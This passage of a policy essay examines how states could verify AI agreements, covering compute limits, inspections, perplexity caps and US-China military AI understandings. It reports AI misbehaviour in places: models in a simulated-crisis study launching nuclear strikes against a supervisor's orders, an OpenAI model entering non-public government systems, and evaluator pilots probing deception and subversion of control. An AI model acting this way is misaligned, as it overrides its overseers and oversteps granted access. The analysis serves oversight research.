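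| Network taps | Jointly approved devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, while secure computers repeat parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
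| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals reveal violations | Other states may find the evidence hard to confirm |

If each layer had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, together they would have an 88 percent chance of catching it. But Arden could not put taps or sensors in a data centre it didn't know about. If Brenn hid a whole site and Arden had to rely on the last three layers, the chance would fall to 66 percent.

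### What happens on suspicion

The two reports on verification add little about consequences. Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, or treat the refusal itself as a breach. If a monitoring device could also shut down chips, they want several parties to approve its use for enforcement.

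The MIRI draft goes much further. Under it, any unauthorised project above the limits would be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. A technical body could order a pause if an approved training run produced worrying behaviour. Responses to a violation would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means. The draft also includes a procedure for settling disputes, meant to prevent unnecessary action.

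The proposed procedure for challenge inspections has a serious flaw because, as written, it would let either the United States or China block an inspection of itself. The American and Chinese members of an executive council would have to approve each inspection, and the council would decide by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no single state can block an inspection. If one government blocked an inspection, the other could still use its own intelligence, but it would lose the most direct way to settle a suspicion.

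Moving chips into a few declared sites would also make them easier to attack in a crisis. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it would deter cheating, but a government worried about its security might see it as a reason not to sign. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about inspections in general.

### What isn't ready

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods in their survey need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access could often do without those methods. Baker and colleagues think states could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

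The MIRI draft would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. The draft calls its numbers guesses and acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for an agreement. It suggests building up to one, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Avellar suggests that checks on exported chips could provide practice in methods that a wider agreement might need.

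### Checking computing work in private

A company or government would want to keep parts of a training run secret, including the data, code and finished weights. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check the run without revealing them.

One way to check a training run is to repeat part of it. Brenn could save its model at regular intervals and give Arden a digital fingerprint of each version, along with fingerprints of the code and data. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if Brenn altered them. Arden would later choose intervals at random, and a secure computer that both sides trusted would repeat the calculations for those intervals.

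The IAEA's sampling formula applies here too. If Brenn had divided the run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50, Arden could repeat 45 and have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false interval. This would take 4.5 percent of the original computing. But identical calculations can give slightly different answers on different machines, so the check must allow small discrepancies without letting a false record pass. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for code and data designed to fool partial checks. The trusted computer is another obstacle, because each side would suspect the other of tampering with it.

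A perfect match would show that Brenn did the work it declared, but Arden would also need to know whether the chips had time for anything else. Brenn's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If Arden can confirm how 6.9 million of those were used, 300,000 remain unexplained. At 40 percent utilisation, they could supply 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the amount the MIRI draft would ban. At full speed they could supply 1.1 × 10^24, slightly more than the limit. Whether Brenn passes therefore depends on the best utilisation it could achieve, and Baker and colleagues list estimating that as an open problem. Arden would also have to add up the unexplained hours from month to month, or Brenn could spread a banned run over several months.

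Another method limits connections between chips. Engineers could link 128 chips closely together but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run, which requires chips to exchange huge numbers of corrections to the weights. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. They worry mainly that future training methods may need less communication.

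A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

### Power, tests and insiders

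Electricity use can help reveal a large data centre. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, while sixteen draw about as much as a few household ovens. Inside a known data centre, power readings show how hard chips are working. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these readings can reliably distinguish training from other work if a state tries to disguise it, although temporary access to the code would help.

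Evaluation results, or scores on tests of what a model can or will do, are closer to what governments fear. The monitor must first confirm that it has the right model. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code, could let Arden test Brenn's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. But existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a hostile state, and a secure test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing.

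Tests of a finished model can also come too late because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, agreed to several pilot projects in November 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit flaws in scoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six evaluators will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring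 out this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. By 4 December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which might prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The project has months to run, so it is too early to know what the evaluators will find. OpenAI invited them, whereas a government facing a rival's inspectors would have much more reason to restrict access.

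Incident reports are relatively easy to collect but difficult to interpret. If one party reports 40 dangerous malfunctions and another reports four, the first may have worse safeguards or may be looking harder. Penalizing every reported incident would encourage both to look less. Reports are more useful when they lead to a joint inquiry and the penalties are for concealing incidents.

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that instruments miss. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With only 20 people it falls to 18 percent, and a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues therefore consider whistleblower programmes relatively easy to set up but uncertain in effect. A programme would also have to protect people from their own government, which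 may regard giving information to foreign inspectors as treason.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick based on the model instead of the computing that went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

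log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large collection of data.

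Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified milestone. If a better algorithm achieved the same score with a third of the calculations, the model would use less of a FLOP allowance but be just as close to a perplexity limit.

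OpenAI also published scores for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the latest score in less than four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate. The test used a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the size of the change is uncertain.

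Anthropic, OpenAI's American rival, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own trend and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results in tasks such as solving problems or writing code.

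The record strongly supports Kaplan's point about capability. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

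Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as among the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for them, especially since companies facing a cap would put more effort into other methods.

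Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Averaging over characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same test passage.

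A limit based on pre-training perplexity gives companies a reason to make their models score badly on that measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English but could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities.

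Larsen and colleagues worry that companies would keep improving their algorithms while a perplexity limit was in place, then advance very quickly once the limit rose or someone broke it. They still think the limit would be useful, especially alongside limits on other kinds of progress.

### From companies to governments

Pachocki's proposal concerns companies, and it lacks two things that a conditional agreement between states would need. Larsen and colleagues note that he does not name anyone to judge compliance. His post also ties the end of a limit to progress in safety, not to how other developers behave. States would have to decide whether one government could stop observing the limit if another crossed it.

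A common test and a way to run it privately might carry over to states. So might a limit that rises only after an agreed safety milestone, although two governments could disagree about whether they had reached it. Voluntary publication would not be enough, because Arden would need evidence that Brenn had handed over its best model for testing and had no better one in a military laboratory. A perplexity limit between states would therefore still depend on finding and monitoring chips.

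### Efficiency and capability added later

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. The 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after a little over four to keep preventing models of the same capability. The largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers.

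Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design, for example, cut the necessary calculations by an estimated factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. OpenAI's scores have recently fallen faster, which may mean that efficiency is now improving faster, but larger training runs would also have lowered them.

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes manageable. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs. But testing a new idea takes much less equipment than a large training run, and its inventor might do it where inspectors couldn't see. Governments are unlikely to find this restriction easier to accept than a limit on chips.

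A model can also become more capable after training by using more computing power for each answer, and a limit on training compute doesn't count that extra computing. Scher and colleagues would rather stop dangerous models from being trained than control how people use them, because controlling use would require more intrusive measures. For models that already exist, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a secure, closely monitored data centre. This can't work for a model whose weights are public.

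### Hidden chips and late warning

A state that wanted to break a limit could use undeclared chips or divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think cheating would probably involve widely distributed training, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The table shows how quickly hidden H100s could reach the MIRI limits at 40 percent utilisation. Scattered chips would take longer because they communicate less efficiently.

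| Hidden H100s | Time to train a new model with 10^24 FLOP | Time to train an existing model further with 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 100 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours |

An inventory of chips would have to be extremely accurate. Even the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 10,000, enough to reach the limit for a new model in three days. The draft also lets a state keep groups of up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and one such group could reach the limit for further training in six months.

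If states updated a register every 90 days, it could not give enough warning of a three-day training run. Advance approval and continuous monitoring could prevent such a run at a declared site, but not at a hidden one. If Arden discovered the violation a week later, Brenn would already have the model and could have copied it. Dismantling the data centre would limit what Brenn could do next, but Brenn would still have the model.

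Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips makes a sudden violation easier. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to respond. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep benefiting from existing AI models. Their agreement would therefore need inspectors who could recognise a banned run within days, and governments prepared to act on what the inspectors found.

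## Indicators for the military use of AI

Since 2024, the United States and China have reached three understandings about keeping humans in control of AI and warning each other when something goes wrong. None is a treaty, and the public knows the terms only from summit summaries and officials' statements. The two countries have not agreed to limit chips or training compute.

### What the two governments agreed

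In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the two countries had never agreed on this before, and China had reportedly spent months resisting any talks on nuclear arms. The agreement required little change from Washington, because a Biden administration memorandum had set a similar rule for American forces a month earlier.

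The second understanding grew out of trade talks in New York in September 2026, where the two delegations discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited the White House, and each government published its own version of the result, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese version kept "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News'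 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The next session of the dialogue was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 republished. The agenda covers nearly everything the September announcements left out. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to report.

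It is unclear whether the session took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred a question about the date to another department, 华尔街见闻 reported. By 17 November neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said their meeting would advance the dialogue. The two leaders discussed AI, but neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session.

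The third understanding came from that Shenzhen meeting, and only Bessent has described it in detail. In a television interview on 20 November, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

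The first promise covers every decision, down to a single drone firing at a single truck. The last covers only the start of a large operation, so machines could choose targets for weeks after a person gave the order.

China has not publicly confirmed any of the three. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

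### Which parts are missing

The table compares the three understandings with the four parts of a conditional commitment.

| Understanding | Obligation | Indicator | Compliance finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a channel; no published duty to use it | None; no public definition of an incident | None | None |
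| Military decisions, November 2026 | Involve humans, either in every decision or only in major operations | None | None | None |

Neither government has said publicly that its restraint depends on the other's. Russia, by contrast, promised to respect the New START limits only while the United States did so, although it was vague about monitoring.

The statements closest to conditions concern AI development, and both sides used them as reasons to hold back. On 8 September Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In a post, the Chinese state broadcaster argued that Washington must first prove that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. Each side implied that it might act if the other did, but neither made an offer the other could accept.

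The missing parts matter less for nuclear weapons than for other forces. Leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision to start a nuclear war under human control whatever their rivals do, so the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma is small. It is much larger for drones or missile defence, where the side that waits for a person's approval may lose to the side that doesn't. The Shenzhen understanding therefore needs monitoring more than the Lima one does.

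### Why human control is hard to observe

Suppose Brenn has a drone that finds targets but fires only if an operator approves. That restriction may be a few lines of software. Brenn could remove it from a thousand drones overnight and restore it before inspectors arrived. The drones would look and fly the same and carry the same weapons. Even an inspector who read the code on one drone would not know what the others were running, or what Brenn would install on the first day of a war.

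Limits on nuclear missiles have been easier to verify than limits on military AI would be. Under the INF Treaty, nuclear inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons it gave off. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that experts on both sides can check such physical measurements against an objective standard. Researchers are trying to work out what an AI model is doing from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

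Human control is also a matter of degree. An officer who must approve 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each, and may approve whatever the computer suggests. Warships have for decades carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. A strict reading of Bessent's first version would forbid those guns, and a loose reading of his last would permit almost anything after the initial order.

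AI may also influence a decision long before a human makes it. The US Defense Department plans to link its nuclear communications to a wider command network in which AI sorts and analyses information for commanders. If a false warning from such a system persuaded a president to launch, a human would still have made the decision, as the Lima understanding requires.

Finally, a system might ask for permission and ignore the answer. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 language models in simulated crises, in which models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now old and the crises were imaginary, but the result shows that a monitor would have to check both whether the system asks for permission and whether a refusal stops it.

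### Doctrine, test records and exercises

Published doctrine is the easiest indicator to obtain. A rival can learn from it which decisions officers must make themselves and who may authorise exceptions. A government could secretly order its forces to follow a different rule, but it would be hard to train thousands of officers in that rule without somebody noticing. Doctrine is most useful as a baseline. If Brenn has published a rule that an officer must approve every strike, Arden can later ask why a particular drone fired without approval. Doctrine is much less useful for predicting what Brenn would do under attack, because a commander can suspend a rule in minutes.

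Records of tests and legal reviews relate more directly to the equipment. They could show that Brenn had tested whether a drone stops when an operator refuses permission or the radio link fails. But Brenn would choose which records to hand over, and could supply those of an older or safer version. A digital fingerprint of the software would tie each record to a specific version. Inspectors could then check whether drones they picked at random were running that version, though only on the day of the visit. The records would also be sensitive. A report on how a drone behaves when it loses contact with its operator would help an enemy decide how to jam it. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of danger makes honest states refuse inspectors.

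Observers at an exercise would learn most if they could interfere with the system, for example by choosing when an operator refuses permission or by cutting the radio link. A drone that fired anyway would be strong evidence against Brenn, but one that waited would show only that this drone, with this software, waited while foreigners were watching. Brenn could load special software for the day, so the observers should choose drones from ordinary units shortly before the exercise. Even then, a planned exercise can't reproduce the pressure to remove the approval step when hundreds of missiles are arriving.

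### Notifications and logs

Incident notifications work differently because they concern failures that have already happened. A government that promptly admits that one of its systems acted without authority gives its rival information it might not otherwise have had, and accepts some damage to its own reputation. Timeliness is easy to measure if both sides agree on when to start counting. A notification that arrives before the other side notices the incident is much better evidence of good faith than an admission made after the incident is public.

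The number of notifications is harder to interpret, as is the number of malfunctions reported during AI development. A state could also appear open by regularly reporting trivial faults while omitting serious ones. Notifications are therefore better evidence of a government's openness than of its officers' control over their machines, and they are of little use unless the other side can find incidents itself.

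An AI incident at a company can cross borders without any government intending it. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese ministry during a crisis, officials there might well have suspected an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries about this kind of misreading because the American and Chinese governments share no criteria for when to give notice or how to respond.

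Logs can show more about human control than the other indicators, but only after something has gone wrong. A good log would record what the sensors detected, what the system recommended, who approved it and when. If an officer took 40 seconds over one strike and one second over each of the next fifty, investigators would have reason to doubt that anyone was really deciding. But a log can't show what the officer understood, and it may be destroyed along with the drone.

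Brenn could forge a log after an incident, so each side could send the other a fingerprint of its logs every night, which would reveal any later change. Brenn could still record false entries from the start, or keep some drones off the system altogether. But it would have to do so before knowing which entries would matter, which is harder than editing the records of a known incident.

### How much to seek now

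Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September steps as confidence-building measures. They include no verification or enforcement, and she expects them neither to restrain innovation nor to change the balance of power in AI, but they might reduce the risk that an accident leads to escalation. This seems the right way to judge them, because a hotline, like the annual naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, can be useful even if neither side has promised to give anything up.

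The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, wanted more from the September talks. Its main concern was that people could lose control of the most advanced AI models, in civilian or military hands. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition;
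3. a working group with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control;
5. a joint statement by the two presidents.

The governments announced something close to the first and third. The second would have done the most to prepare for a conditional agreement, because it could have set the threshold at which an obligation begins. The think tank also saw possible benefits in publishing American research on control even if China published none. The United States would then be giving up secrecy unconditionally, which would be sensible if it gains when Chinese models become safer.

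The think tank considers China's demand for rules on American companies mostly met, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require outside audits of advanced models from January 2028. This is rather generous to the United States, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal government has kept its framework for reviewing models secret, so China can't see how strict it is.

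Others would ask for less. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns against signing anything, while researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing stress the limits on transparency. Caution about signing makes most sense for a promise like the Shenzhen one, which would constrain whichever government took it more seriously while the other could ignore it undetected. It is a weaker objection to a warning channel, which either side can stop using with little loss. Limits on transparency are a good reason to start with fingerprints and incident notices, which reveal less than test records.

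Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of dangerous military AI applications. They think it may be too early for such limits because companies lead AI development, progress is faster than negotiation, and the technology is digital and needs less distinctive infrastructure than nuclear weapons do. They recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime, and want AI researchers to lead on verification because arms control experts can't do it alone.

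The paper describes as arms control a proposed form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI, but this example fits its own definition badly. A threat of sabotage can restrain a rival without any diplomacy, and it gives that rival a strong reason to hide what it is doing. The paper makes a stronger case for research, citing an earlier proposal that states agree on levels of autonomy for weapons, which would let governments specify which decisions a person must make.

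### An incident agreement between Arden and Brenn

Suppose Arden and Brenn agree to report any case in which an AI system, without a responsible person's approval, enters the other's territory, aims or fires a weapon at its forces, or breaks into its government's computers. They must give notice within 15 minutes of discovery if a weapon is moving towards the other side, and within 24 hours for a computer intrusion. Discovery means the moment a person opens the first alarm. Otherwise, Brenn could postpone the deadline by saying its investigation was unfinished. Each side also sends the other a nightly fingerprint of its logs.

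At 02:10 one night in March, Brenn's operators open an alarm showing that an armed drone has lost its radio link and is heading into Arden's waters. They warn Arden at 02:19, after Arden's radar has picked up the drone but before anyone has fired. Arden's navy tracks the drone until it runs out of fuel. A six-hour deadline for warnings would have been easier for Brenn to meet but useless to the sailors deciding whether to shoot.

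In May, Arden's technicians discover that a Brenn AI agent was inside a port authority's computers in February. Brenn had not reported the intrusion and may have concealed it or failed to notice it, so Arden asks for the logs. The logs match the fingerprints from February and show that an officer opened an alarm on the 9th and dismissed it as a fault four minutes later. Brenn missed the deadline, but one officer's mistake is a more likely explanation than an order to hide the intrusion.

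Arden can also estimate how much it has missed. Over the year Brenn reports 12 incidents, and Arden independently finds 10, including 6 of those 12. If Arden is equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents, Brenn reports about 60 percent of them, which suggests a total of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Eight of these incidents went unreported. Arden found four of them and presumably missed the other four. The estimate is rough, because one more match would have lowered the total to 17 and one fewer would have raised it to 24. It is also probably too low, since Brenn has the most reason to report incidents it expects Arden to notice anyway.

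The response depends on what Brenn knew:

| What Arden concludes | Response |
|---|---|
| Brenn reported on time | No penalty; experts from both sides review the cause |
| Brenn reported late, did not notice or misread an alarm | Written explanation within three days and logs within 30 |
| Brenn knew and chose not to report | Arden stops sharing its methods for testing AI systems for six months |
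| Brenn did so again within two years, or its logs do not match their fingerprints | Arden also stops admitting observers to its exercises until both sides agree on how to restart |

Arden treats the February intrusion as a misread alarm. If more alarms were supposedly misread in the same way, Arden would have reason to choose the next response.

The agreement has to leave a state better off reporting an incident than concealing it. Suppose reporting an incident causes Brenn 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, and Arden finds half of all unreported incidents. Brenn does better by reporting only if getting caught would cause it more than 2 units of harm. If Arden found only one in five, the harm from getting caught would have to exceed 5 units. A penalty of 0.5 units for every reported incident would raise these thresholds to 3 and 7.5, so the agreement does not penalize prompt reports.

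Arden keeps the warning channel open whatever Brenn does, because closing it would also endanger Arden, which may one night need to explain a runaway drone of its own. The agreement therefore needs a separate benefit that Arden can withhold. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Access to such methods could serve as the benefit, but it would deter concealment only if Brenn valued six months of access at least twice as much as it valued avoiding embarrassment.
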